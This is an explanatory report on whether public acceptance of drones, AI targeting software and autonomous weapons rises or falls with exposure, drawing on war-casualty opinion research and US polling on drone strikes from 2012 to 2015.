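# Whether public tolerance of automated lethal force grows or shrinks with exposure

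## What tolerance, exposure and automation mean, and how change is measured

Automated lethal force is killing in which machines do some or all of the finding, choosing or striking of targets. The term covers drones that a crew flies from another continent, software that proposes targets to a headquarters, and weapons that pick their own targets after launch. Armed forces have used all three in war. Pollsters and political scientists have tracked the public's reaction, building on older research into how soldiers' deaths reduced support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

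Governments have a practical reason to care about that reaction. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *Beyond Killer Robots* that public opinion can be a permissive consensus that leaves armed forces free to adopt military AI, or campaigners can turn it into a limit. Evidence on whether that limit loosens or tightens as automated killing becomes familiar is easy to misread, because "automated", "accept" and "familiar" each have several meanings.

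### From remote control to autonomy

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies a weapon by what its operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The same approach works for the whole range of automated lethal force.

Remotely operated drones are at the manual end of the automation scale, because a person flies the aircraft and fires its weapons from a distance. The crew of the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, sits in a ground station, watches the video feed and releases the missile.

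In decision support, AI analyses data and proposes targets or attacks, and people decide what to do with the proposals. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and marks possible targets for staff to review. Such software doesn't fire anything, so rules written for weapons don't fit it well. *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that runs the whole sequence from detection to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

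A weapon can also do nearly everything itself but still need a person to approve each strike, an arrangement specialists call a human in the loop. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate in swarms. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an essay on the law and national security website Just Security, reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack or abort. The value of that human decision depends on how much time the operator has. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds, because a person with less than a few seconds to think can end up approving strikes without really judging them.

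An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, has arguably met this definition since the early 1990s. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, can reportedly use AI to find and strike targets with no link to an operator. The Pentagon's definition also includes weapons whose attacks a supervisor can stop but need not approve, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

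The boundary between the last two stages depends on how an army uses the machine. Libyan government forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in the country's civil war, and a 2021 United Nations report led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a person carries out its precision strikes. Newspaper readers cannot tell which account is right, and poll respondents who hear "autonomous weapon" may picture a weapon at almost any of these stages.

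Respondents may also wrongly assume that an American rule requires a human in the loop. Officials and commentators often refer to such a rule, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that none exists. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

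### Tolerance and exposure

Tolerance, as used here, is the share of a public that accepts a given use of force and how little that share falls when harm is reported. Suppose 60% of a public accept a drone strike that kills only its target, and 45% accept the same strike after reading that it also killed ten civilians. The level is 60% and the drop is 15 points. If the figures ten years later are 60% and 55%, the level is the same but the drop is only 5 points, so the public has become much more tolerant. A pollster who asked only about the strike without civilian deaths would miss this change.

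In much research on AI, acceptance has the narrower meaning of people's willingness to use the technology themselves. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies for *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and criticise researchers for often treating acceptance as interchangeable with perception, attitude, opinion and trust. Hardly any poll respondents will ever operate a weapon, so in research on automated lethal force, acceptance means approval of what an armed force does on the public's behalf.

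Exposure means contact with automated force or with AI, and its form varies widely. Most of the public knows automated force only through news of strikes. That news depends on what governments disclose and what editors publish, so a campaign can grow while the public sees less of it.

Personal use of AI is far more common and has nothing to do with war. Jungherr and colleagues reason that people who know little about military technology may judge it by the AI they do know, such as chatbots and recommendation systems. If so, a good experience with a writing assistant could make someone more relaxed about AI that picks targets.

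Living near a war is the most direct form of contact and the hardest to study. The nine countries in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues include Finland and Taiwan, which face threatening neighbours, but not Ukraine, where drones are part of daily life. Fearing an attack is different from experiencing one, so findings about Finns may not carry over to Ukrainians.

Exposure also varies with the degree of automation. Americans have had more than twenty years of news about remotely operated drones, but their exposure to autonomous weapons has barely begun. Activists at the Geneva arms talks in November 2026 said these weapons had been used in only a few instances and had not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most evidence about long exposure therefore comes from remotely operated drones, and applying it to autonomous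 weapons is an inference. This gap in exposure may close. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to reach initial capability by October 2027.

### Three possible answers

Tolerance may harden, meaning that acceptance rises with exposure or changes less after new reports of harm. Habituation, in which people react less to something because they have encountered it repeatedly, would produce this. So would a judgement that the weapons work and spare soldiers' lives.

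Tolerance may instead shrink as reports of mistakes and civilian deaths accumulate and people stop giving the technology the benefit of the doubt.

Or people may stop following the strikes without changing their opinion of them, and would still give that opinion if the subject came up again. Each answer implies a different pattern.

| | Share accepting a strike in repeated polls | Drop when respondents read of civilian deaths | Share following the news of strikes |
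|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance hardens | Rises, or stays level while the drop shrinks | Shrinks over the years | Could go either way |
| Tolerance erodes | Falls | Stays the same or grows | Could go either way |
| Attention fades, opinion stays put | Stays level | Stays the same | Falls |

Flat poll results could therefore mean that people have hardened, that their attention has faded, or that exposure has had no effect. The middle column distinguishes hardening from fading attention. If people have only stopped paying attention, they should react as strongly as before when a researcher shows them the civilian deaths. If they have hardened, they will react less strongly. The difference matters to a legislature because a scandal can still rouse an inattentive public but may have little effect on a hardened one.

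### What each kind of evidence can show

Most evidence on public attitudes to AI comes from surveys. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments.

A single poll records opinion at one moment, so a difference between groups in that poll is not evidence that opinion changed over time. In the nine-country survey, which Ipsos conducted with 9,000 people in January 2026, respondents who saw AI as beneficial to society were more supportive of its military uses. Good experiences with AI may carry over to weapons, but the result fits just as well with the idea that some people like new technology of every kind, and liked it before they ever used a chatbot.

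The basic way to detect change is to repeat a poll, putting the same question to a new sample at a later date. Repeated polls measure only net change. If a tenth of the public turns against drone strikes while another tenth comes to support them, the result stays the same. Repeated polls also cannot identify the cause of a change, because much besides exposure will have happened between the two dates.

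In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once. This shows who changed their minds, and whether those who began using AI or moved closer to a war changed more than the rest. But panels are expensive, and people drop out of them. Those who stay may think harder about the subject because they are asked about it repeatedly.

In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read different versions of a scenario, so differences in their answers can be traced to the wording. One group might read about a strike by a remotely operated drone and another about the same strike by an autonomous weapon. This design gives firmer evidence of cause than any other, but it measures the effect of one paragraph, read once, minutes before the answer. Years of headlines may affect opinion differently. Respondents have also seen those headlines before the experiment, so if a new report of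 civilian deaths changes nobody's answer, people may have stopped caring, or they may have already taken such deaths into account.

The best test of hardening would combine two of these designs by running the same experiment on new samples several years apart and comparing the size of the reaction.

### How large a shift has to be

Any sample differs a little from the public it represents. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the range within which the true answer likely falls. For a random sample of 1,000 people who split about evenly, the variance of the result is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 1.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is about 3 points.

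A change between two polls has a wider margin, as the Pew Research Center warns readers of election coverage, because both polls are off by some unknown amount. The two variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 4.4 points. If support for drone strikes falls from 52% to 48% between two such polls, the drop may be due to chance. Several polls that all move in the same direction are better evidence of a change than the difference between any two consecutive polls.

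The threshold rises quickly for the comparisons that matter most here. Among 300 Republicans in each poll, a shift has to exceed about 8 points. An experiment that divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500 can reliably detect a gap of about 6 points between them. To show that the reaction to civilian deaths has shrunk, a researcher must compare the gaps in two experiments, which involves four groups of 500 and raises the threshold to nearly 9 points. Such a study would barely have detected the change in the invented example above, where the drop went from 15 points to 5. Experiments of ordinary size can easily miss real hardening, so a finding of "no change" is weak evidence that none took place.

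Panels can detect smaller changes because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's answers in the two rounds correlate at 0.6, the threshold for a statistically significant change with 1,000 respondents falls from 4.4 points to about 2.8.

All these figures apply only to polls that use random sampling and unchanged methods, and many polls do neither. According to the Pew Research Center, 61% of the American organisations that published national surveys in both 2016 and 2022 changed their methods in between. Cheap opt-in samples, whose members volunteer, account for much of the growth in polling. Switching from telephone calls to an opt-in web panel can by itself change a result, and the margin of error does not include that change.

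### What else moves the answers

Question wording is the most common source of false trends. Pollsters variously ask whether people "approve of" a strike, "support" it or find it "appropriate", and the answers are not interchangeable. The nine-country survey asked about an AI-controlled "defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield" without human intervention. This description mentions no civilians and is about as favourable as a description of an autonomous weapon could be, yet it was still the least accepted of the six uses in every country. Acceptance would presumably have been lower if the question had said "killer robots". The survey's item for lethal force with a human in the loop describes AI that suggests attack options during combat but never mentions that a person approves the strike, so by the definitions above it measures opinion of decision support. The wording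 of American polls on strikes against suspected drug boats in 2025 and 2026 also needs close reading.

People tend to judge a military operation partly by who ordered it, so when the White House changes hands, Republicans and Democrats can swap positions on drone strikes without either group changing its view of drones. National totals hide this swap, and the party subsamples that would show it are subject to the 8-point threshold.

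Polls also differ in the enemy and the purpose of the operation they ask about. In the nine-country data, hawkish respondents were more supportive of military AI, and so were Europeans who distrusted Russia. A 2013 poll on strikes against suspected terrorists in Pakistan and a 2026 poll on the bombing of Iran are separated by thirteen years of exposure, but they also concern different enemies and different wars. The polls alone cannot separate these effects.

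## Soldiers' deaths and support for war, 1950 to 2011

The longest record of how a public reacts as war deaths accumulate concerns the deaths of its own soldiers. American pollsters asked about the Korean War within weeks of its start in 1950, about Vietnam in the 1960s, and about Iraq from 2003 until American troops left in 2011. Political scientists have argued for half a century about what the answers mean. Their research is relevant to automated force because it covers the best-studied case of people possibly getting used to killing, and because it supplies the theories for predicting what happens when a government can strike without putting a soldier in danger.

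### A logarithmic curve

In 1971 the political scientist John Mueller gathered the polls that had asked Americans whether their country had been right to go to war in Korea or Vietnam. Support fell in both wars. It fell quickly in Korea, where casualties came in a rush, and slowly in Vietnam, where they built up over years, so neither the length of the war nor the plain count of casualties gave the same pattern twice. The logarithm of the count did. The core of Mueller's article, which Janda, in *Mueller*, reprints for students of statistics, is a pair of regression equations:

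Korea: support (%) = 114.46 − 14.89 × log₁₀(casualties)

Vietnam: support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties)

Casualties here means all Americans killed, wounded or missing up to the date of the poll. A base-10 logarithm rises by one when the number is multiplied by ten, so each tenfold rise in casualties lowers support by about 15 points. The slopes for the two wars differ by less than a point, which is less than either slope's standard error (2.38 and 1.15).

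| Casualties so far | Support, Korea | Support, Vietnam | Points lost with the next 1,000 casualties (Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.8% | 74.4% | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 54.9% | 58.6% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 40.0% | 42.9% | 0.06 |

In the Korean equation, support for the war falls 14.9 points as casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and another 14.9 points as they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. The second drop is spread over 90,000 additional casualties instead of 9,000, so on average each one lowers support by a tenth as much.

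The equations account for 83% of the variation in polls about the Korean War and 90% in those about Vietnam. Some of the Korean War polls asked whether the country was right to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion". Mueller estimated that this phrase added 15.5 points to support, slightly more than the drop in support from a tenfold rise in casualties.

### Getting used to deaths, or losing the doubters

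Mueller saw two possible reasons for the flattening. Americans might have become habituated to the costs, so that a loss that shocked them in the first months hardly registered in the third year. The other possibility, which can be called sorting, is that people with misgivings turned against the war early, leaving a core of supporters whom little could move. Sorting would flatten the curve even if no individual became less sensitive to deaths.

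Mueller found that support drops 15 points with each tenfold rise in casualties, which could happen whether or not people's tolerance changes with exposure. Suppose each person has a fixed number of casualties at which they turn against the war. If 15% of the public reach that number between 1,000 and 10,000 casualties and another 15% between 10,000 and 100,000, support drops 15 points over each of those ranges.

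Surveys about Iraq suggest that breaking points are spread out in roughly this way. In the late 1990s the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans how many military deaths they would accept to keep Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 30,000, but the median was 500 and the most common answer was 100, as Louis Klarevas pointed out in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006), his published exchange of letters with Gelpi and Reifler. Some 46% would accept more than 500 deaths and 25% more than 5,000. The share thus fell 21 points for a tenfold rise in deaths, not far from Mueller's 15, among people who had no current war to get used to.

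Polls taken during the Iraq war allow a rougher test of whether exposure hardened people. If it had, the share willing to accept 5,000 deaths should have risen as the toll passed 500 and then 1,000. Gelpi and Reifler describe that share as fairly steady, at 25 to 30%. They do report a rise from 23% to 33% between March and October 2004, but the United States handed sovereignty back to an Iraqi government in those months, and growing confidence in the war would explain the rise just as well as habituation would.

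The evidence therefore favors sorting, but only slightly, because each of these surveys questioned a new sample instead of following the same people as deaths rose. Mueller also leaned toward sorting in a 2005 passage quoted in Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq*. He wrote that reluctant supporters left quickly and that support fell more slowly once only firmer supporters remained.

People may also have lost count. In August 2007, 54% of Americans could pick the approximate number of US troops killed in Iraq, then about 3,500. By early 2008, when the toll was close to 4,000, only 28% could, according to *Awareness of Iraq War Fatalities Plummets* (Heimlich, 2008). Most wrong answers were too low, and 35% of respondents put the toll at about 3,000. Someone who stopped following the count at 3,000 will not react to the 4,000th death because their attention has faded, not because they have hardened.

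### Casualties or the calendar

Cumulative casualties can only rise, and support for a long war usually falls, so the two will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Mueller acknowledged in 1971 that any variable that rose steadily during the wars would have fitted support reasonably well. He defended using casualties on the grounds that their logarithm fitted best and made two wars fought at very different paces look alike.

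Iraq fit the pattern less well. Mueller wrote in 2005 that support for the war had fallen far more quickly, casualty for casualty, than in Korea or Vietnam, and he called the speed of the drop remarkable. The blogger Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, thought it remarkable only to someone who expected casualties to explain everything, and took it as a sign that Americans judge wars by more than their own losses.

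Sidman and Norpoth (2012) made the most thorough statistical challenge, in *Fighting to win*. Public opinion in one month resembles opinion the month before, so a run of polls contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Correcting for this is hard when pollsters skip months, and Mueller's Korean polls covered only 20 months out of 39. Sidman and Norpoth added polls with similar questions and used a Kalman filter, which estimates missing values from the observations on either side of the gap. They also controlled for two sudden events, the Chinese army's entry into Korea in late 1950 and the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when Communist forces attacked across South Vietnam.

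With a simple regression, Sidman and Norpoth found that each tenfold rise in deaths went with a 20.5-point fall in support for the Korean War and a 9.6-point fall for the Vietnam War. After the corrections, the Korean effect disappeared and the Vietnam effect shrank to 3.6 points. Chinese intervention alone lowered support for the Korean War by about 22 points, and the Tet Offensive eventually lowered support for the Vietnam War by about 14. They conclude that casualties had little or no effect on support.

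Sidman and Norpoth's estimates don't quite support that conclusion. Their corrected estimate for Korea is +1.6 points with a standard error of 14.5, so the 95% range runs from about −27 to +30 and includes Mueller's −15. The Korean data are too limited to show whether casualties mattered. The Chinese attack also killed many Americans in a short time, so a control for the attack absorbs some of whatever effect those deaths had. For Vietnam, their own figures show support rising from 47% in November 1964 to 57% by January 1966, then falling ten points before Tet while casualties grew. Sidman and Norpoth stress that support was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, before large-scale American intervention, but that comparison leaves out the rise and fall in between. Their work does establish that the smooth curve misses sudden changes in support, and that events which changed the outlook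 of a war moved opinion more sharply than daily casualties did.

### Recent, local and unequal losses

Other critics still treated casualties as the main explanation but counted them differently. In *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), Gartner and Segura argued that the cumulative total leaves out what is happening now. Using the polls Mueller had used, they found that recent casualties helped explain opinion when losses were accelerating.

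Gartner (2008), in *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War*, then tested the idea in six experiments with almost 3,000 people, three about Iraq and three about invented interventions. Both higher recent losses and a rising trend lowered support. Gartner argues that people use casualties to judge where a war is heading. Eighty deaths this month are bad news if there were 40 last month, but may be good news if there were 160. A public that reasons this way will seem hardened while losses hold steady, because people learn nothing new from a steady toll, but will react again when losses jump. A habituated public would not react to the jump either.

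Later research mostly supported Gartner and Segura on this point. Althaus et al. (2014) summarize the research as suggesting that recent rather than cumulative casualties affect support for war.

A 1997 study by Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening, cited by Sidman and Norpoth, found that casualties cut support for the Vietnam War in local areas with heavy losses. Gartner and Segura (2021), in *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time*, extended the analysis of hometown losses to both Korea and Vietnam and again found a strong link with opinion. Local comparisons help separate the effect of casualties from the effect of time, because two towns in the same month have seen the same news of the war and the same length of fighting.

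Soldiers' deaths also affected how people voted. Musgrave, in *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share*, describes a study that appears to be the one by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen on the 2006 Senate elections. It compared how the Republican vote changed between 2000 and 2006 in states and counties with different numbers of Iraq dead. Republicans did worse where more soldiers had died, which suggests that voters were responding to local deaths and not only to the national toll.

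The two researchers argued in their 2010 book *The Casualty Gap* that poorer and less educated communities have borne a disproportionate share of American war deaths since Korea. In their survey experiments, Americans who learned of this inequality became less willing to accept casualties. Most Americans don't know about it, so the public may react less strongly to a given number of deaths than it would if the losses were evenly spread or the inequality were widely known.

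### Expecting to win

Gelpi, Feaver and Jason Reifler offered the account that most influenced policy. In an article published in the winter of 2005–06, they argued that the public will tolerate casualties as long as it expects the war to succeed, and that even small losses undermine support when it doesn't. Their main evidence was President George W. Bush's approval rating during the Iraq War. Approval rose during the invasion despite American deaths, but fell steadily as deaths mounted after the insurgency began. After the June 2004 transfer of sovereignty, it hovered around 50%, although soldiers kept dying at the same rate.

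According to the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005), the White House recruited Feaver after he presented his analysis of polls about Iraq, and a *New York Times* reporter found his name in the file properties of its published strategy for the war. Officials confirmed that he had helped to draft it.

In the 2006 letters, Klarevas disputed the theory that expecting victory drives support for war. He said that approval of a president also reflects hurricanes and petrol prices. Polls from December 2005 to June 2006 also found that between 54% and 60% of Americans expected the United States to win or succeed in Iraq, while about 60% disapproved of Bush's handling of the war. If the theory were right, a majority could not hold both views. Klarevas thought Americans had stopped asking whether they could win and started asking what good winning would do.

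Gelpi and Reifler replied that Bush's overall approval moved almost in step with approval of his handling of Iraq (a correlation of 0.95). They also said Klarevas was comparing levels, while their claim was about change. Between October 2004 and June 2006, optimism had dropped by about ten points and disapproval had risen by about ten. When they extended their data into 2005, casualties had no effect on approval until shortly after the Iraqi elections that January, then began to erode it again in the spring, as the war went badly. The outcome they cared about was pressure to withdraw, and in June 2006, 50% of Americans still wanted troops to stay until Iraq was stable, while 47% wanted them home as soon as possible.

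Much of this disagreement is about which poll question matters. A voter can dislike a war, think it winnable and oppose leaving. Gelpi and Reifler's measure is better for the narrower question of what forces a government to stop fighting. But their match of ten points for ten is weak evidence, because it rests on a few polls at two dates, and they admit they could only speculate about the period after mid-2005.

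Sidman and Norpoth found a similar pattern in Vietnam. In a February 1968 Gallup poll, seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground.

### Following politicians

A gap that size is weaker evidence than it seems, since support for a war may produce optimism about it: people who back a war are inclined to say it is going well. Adam Berinsky and James Druckman made this objection to Gelpi and his colleagues in 2007. Experiments answer it best, because researchers can tell a randomly chosen group of respondents that a mission will probably succeed. Gelpi and Reifler say that their research includes such experiments.

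Berinsky's own explanation is that people know little and take elite cues, following the politicians they trust. His 2007 article, as summarised in Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, found little sign that citizens weigh a war's costs against its benefits. After Pearl Harbor, leaders of both parties backed the war, and the public kept supporting it through heavy losses. Over Iraq, Republican leaders were strongly in favour and Democratic leaders were divided, and voters split the same way. In this account, battlefield events matter mainly by changing what politicians say.

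If people don't know the death toll, it is hard to see how the toll could change their minds directly. In an exchange on Mystery Pollster's *Iraq the Vote* (2005), a contributor asked Gelpi and his colleagues why they had never measured respondents' own estimates of casualties. The contributor had asked students for estimates and found the answers close to random. But public ignorance varies from war to war. Bennett and Flickinger (2009), in *Americans' Knowledge of U.S. Military Deaths in Iraq*, concluded that estimates were more often accurate for Iraq than for three twentieth-century wars.

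Korea also fits the elite-cue account poorly. In 1951 President Harry Truman, a Democrat, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war and win it. Sidman and Norpoth found that Democrats in a survey that June sided with the general over their own president by five to four. About 70% of those who sided with Truman backed the war, compared with 45% of those who sided with MacArthur. Well-informed Democrats and Republicans were no further apart than poorly informed ones, although Berinsky's theory predicts they would be. This is one survey, and siding with MacArthur is an imperfect measure of having lost hope of victory.

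Baum and Groeling (2010), in *Reality Asserts Itself*, partly reconcile the two camps by considering how elite influence changes during a war. Early on, the president knows far more than the public, and elite rhetoric can distort the public's view of events. As information accumulates, that rhetoric becomes less persuasive.

### Force that risks no soldiers

A drone campaign in which no American can die lacks the variable that most of these theories use to explain falling support. Mueller's equation uses the logarithm of casualties, which is undefined at zero, and its Korean version gives an impossible 114% support at a single casualty. Read loosely, the equation predicts that support starts high and stays there. In Gartner and Segura's account, the public would see no worsening trend and no local funerals, and in Kriner and Shen's, voters would have no unequal sacrifice to resent.

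The expected-success account leads to a similar conclusion. In Gelpi's version, pessimism reduces support by making people unwilling to accept further losses. When no soldiers' lives are at stake, people have much less to accept, so a campaign that is plainly failing could keep its support for years. Berinsky's theory allows the most change in support, since politicians can still disagree about a strike's legality or cost. They have less reason to disagree when no soldiers die, though, and secrecy may prolong the early period that Baum and Groeling describe, in which the government controls most of the facts.

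In all of these predictions, the public would react to soldiers' deaths as strongly as ever, but no soldiers die. This is another reason why steady support for drone strikes need not mean that people have grown used to them.

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must bear the miseries of war themselves will hesitate to start one. If they no longer bear those miseries, they may stop hesitating. In 2007, Miller made this argument about bombing. If planners believe that Americans object only to American deaths, they will rely on air power, keep the public content and be free to fight more wars. Klarevas thinks Americans weigh a war's purpose against its losses and accept more deaths for better causes, which is why they tolerated hundreds of thousands of deaths in the Second World War and no more than a few dozen in Somalia. By this reasoning, they will accept a war for almost any cause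 if no soldiers die.

How much this matters depends on how much soldiers' deaths ever restrained support for war. Mueller counted only three American wars between 1945 and 2005 with sustained ground combat and more than 300 deaths in action, so most interventions in that period did not test that restraint. Miller also notes Mueller's finding that people who were likely to be drafted, or whose close relatives were, did not oppose the wars in Korea and Vietnam noticeably more than others did, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's idea that personal risk makes citizens cautious. Some of the restraint may come from foreign civilian casualties, which Johns and Davies found also lowered support for military action in four survey experiments in the United States and Britain.

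But leaders' beliefs about public opinion can restrain them from using force even if those beliefs are wrong. In a survey reported by the History News Network, 78% of American officers, and nearly as many civilian leaders, agreed that the public would rarely tolerate large numbers of US casualties. When General Hugh Shelton chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he proposed a "Dover test" for any use of force, based on whether Americans were prepared to see flag-draped coffins arrive at Dover Air Force Base. A president who sends only machines passes that test, whichever theory of public opinion is right.

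## Opinion of US drone strikes in America and abroad, 2002 to 2021

For two decades the United States used drones to kill suspected terrorists without putting pilots in danger. The strikes began in Afghanistan in 2001. In 2002 they spread to Yemen, far from any American battlefield, and later to Pakistan and Somalia. *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts about 574 strikes in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia since 2002 and at least 404 in Afghanistan since January 2015. Most took place under President Barack Obama. *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes* (Ceccoli and Bing, 2015) notes that for years the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would neither confirm nor deny that its drone programme existed.

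Micah Zenko's *U.S. Public Opinion on Drone Strikes* lists every major American poll on the subject up to March 2013. The earliest, from September 2011, asked whether missile strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were effective. The next, two months later, asked only about killing American citizens. The first plain approval question came in February 2012, about ten years after the campaign began. Zenko found it remarkable how normal the strikes had become to Americans. He may be right, but his list can't show whether the public grew more tolerant of them before September 2011.

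### One question, asked six times

The best evidence of change comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked Americans the same question six times between 2012 and 2015. It asked whether they approved of US missile strikes from "pilotless aircraft called drones" against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Pew's *Topline Results* (2014) reports three of the results, from its international surveys, and *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* (2015) reports the other three, from its domestic polls.

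| Date | Survey | Approve | Disapprove | No opinion | Approval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | International | 62% | 28% | 10% | 69% |
| June–July 2012 | Domestic | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |
| February 2013 | Domestic | 56% | 26% | 18% | 68% |
| Spring 2013 | International | 61% | 30% | 8% | 67% |
| Spring 2014 | International | 52% | 41% | 7% | 56% |
| May 2015 | Domestic | 58% | 35% | 7% | 62% |

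Between February 2013 and May 2015, Americans' approval of drone strikes hardly changed, while disapproval rose by nine points and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 7%. It looks as though people who had never thought about drones made up their minds, mostly against the strikes. The change was largest among women. In Pew Research Center's *Continued Support for U.S. Drone Strikes* (2013), 25% of women gave no opinion, and by 2015 only 8% did. Disapproval among women rose from 31% to 42% and approval from 44% to 50%.

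The February 2013 reading is unusual. Pew Research Center's *February 7-10, 2013, Omnibus Final Topline* (2013) shows that it came from an omnibus, a survey that asks short sets of questions on unrelated subjects, and far more people than usual declined to answer. Seven months earlier, disapproval was 34%, one point below the 2015 figure, so most of the apparent rise in disapproval depends on the choice of starting point.

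The only large change in the series came between spring 2013 and spring 2014, when approval fell nine points and disapproval rose eleven. Both shifts are well above the 4.4-point threshold for two polls of 1,000, so the change was probably real. A year later, approval had recovered six of the nine points.

Acceptance does not seem to have grown, since approval never rose above its first reading during three years of continued strikes and plentiful news coverage. There is little sign of a steady decline either, because approval recovered in 2015. In a dissertation on opposition to the strikes, Davis (2019) describes a clearer decline, with early support at nearly 70% and a fall of more than ten points as public discussion intensified. Some of that fall probably reflects differences between pollsters, because the earliest polls used the most favourable wording. When the wording is held constant,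 the data best fit an opinion that stayed roughly the same, apart from a one-year drop.

Public attention to drones seems never to have been high, rather than to have faded over time. *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad* (Davis and Newport, 2013) reported that 49% of Americans were following news about drones closely in March 2013, compared with an average of 61% for more than 200 news events that Gallup had measured the same way. Weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had spoken for 13 hours in the Senate to demand an answer on whether the president could order a drone strike on a U.S. citizen on American soil. People who followed the news were slightly more supportive of the strikes than those who did not. Exposure may have increased acceptance, but Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to be following the news (59% to 45%), and they supported the strikes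 more anyway.

The series has two other clues about hardening. The share "very concerned" that strikes endanger innocent civilians fell from 53% in February 2013 to 48% in May 2015, which is at most a faint sign of hardening. The decline is about the smallest that two such samples can detect, and the share at least somewhat concerned stayed at about 80%. The age differences suggest the opposite. Adults under 30 in 2015 had been 16 or younger when the Yemen campaign began, and had grown up with drone strikes in the news. They were the least favourable age group, as 48% approved and 50% disapproved, while every older group had a majority in favour. But young people differ from their elders in many other ways, and Macdonald and Schneider found them the most likely to reject air strikes of any kind, crewed or not.

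Party loyalty explains less than might be expected. In 2015, 74% of Republicans approved of Obama's strikes, compared with 52% of his fellow Democrats. Leaders of both parties mostly backed the campaign, which fits the theory that the public follows elite cues. All six readings date from Obama's presidency, so they cannot show whether the gap between the parties would have reversed under another president.

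### Why other polls gave higher numbers

Polls on the same strikes produced support anywhere from 55% to more than 80%.

| Poll | Whom the strikes target, in the question | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post–ABC News, February 2012 | Terrorist suspects overseas, as a decision of the Obama administration | 83% |
| Fairleigh Dickinson University, December 2012 | "people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States" | 75% (military), 65% (CIA) |
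| Pew, February 2013 | Extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia | 56% |
| Gallup, March 2013 | Suspected terrorists in other countries | 65% |
| AP-GfK, April 2015 | Members of terrorist groups like al-Qaeda | 60% |

The highest figure, which the Pew Research Center cited in its review of the polls, came from a question that attributed the strikes to a sitting president and called the targets terrorists. The Fairleigh Dickinson question assumed that the people under attack were a threat. The news site Talking Points Memo reported that support in that poll was ten points lower when the question named the CIA instead of the military. The question about extremists in named countries reminded respondents that the strikes were happening in places where the United States was not openly at war.

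Gallup asked its question of only half its sample, with a margin of error of six points, so its 65% is consistent with the 61% in the international survey that spring. The target's citizenship and location made a far larger difference. In the same Gallup poll, support dropped to 41% if the suspects abroad were US citizens, to 25% for strikes on suspected terrorists inside the United States, and to 13% if the suspects there were US citizens.

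The AP-GfK poll let people say they neither favoured nor opposed the strikes. Poplin (2015), in *New AP Poll on U.S. Targeted Killing Program*, reports 60% in favour and 13% against. About two weeks later, the Pew question, which had no middle answer, found 58% in favour and 35% against. Support was nearly identical, so the middle answer seems to have drawn almost entirely from opponents. Perhaps a fifth of Americans opposed drone strikes if asked to choose but did not feel strongly about them.

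In late April 2015 Obama announced that a January strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan–Pakistani border had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. AP-GfK conducted its poll in the following days. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Favor Increased Use of Drones Against Terrorists* (2015), also based on interviews from those days, found likely voters still strongly in favour. Support for the programme was no lower than in polls taken before the announcement.

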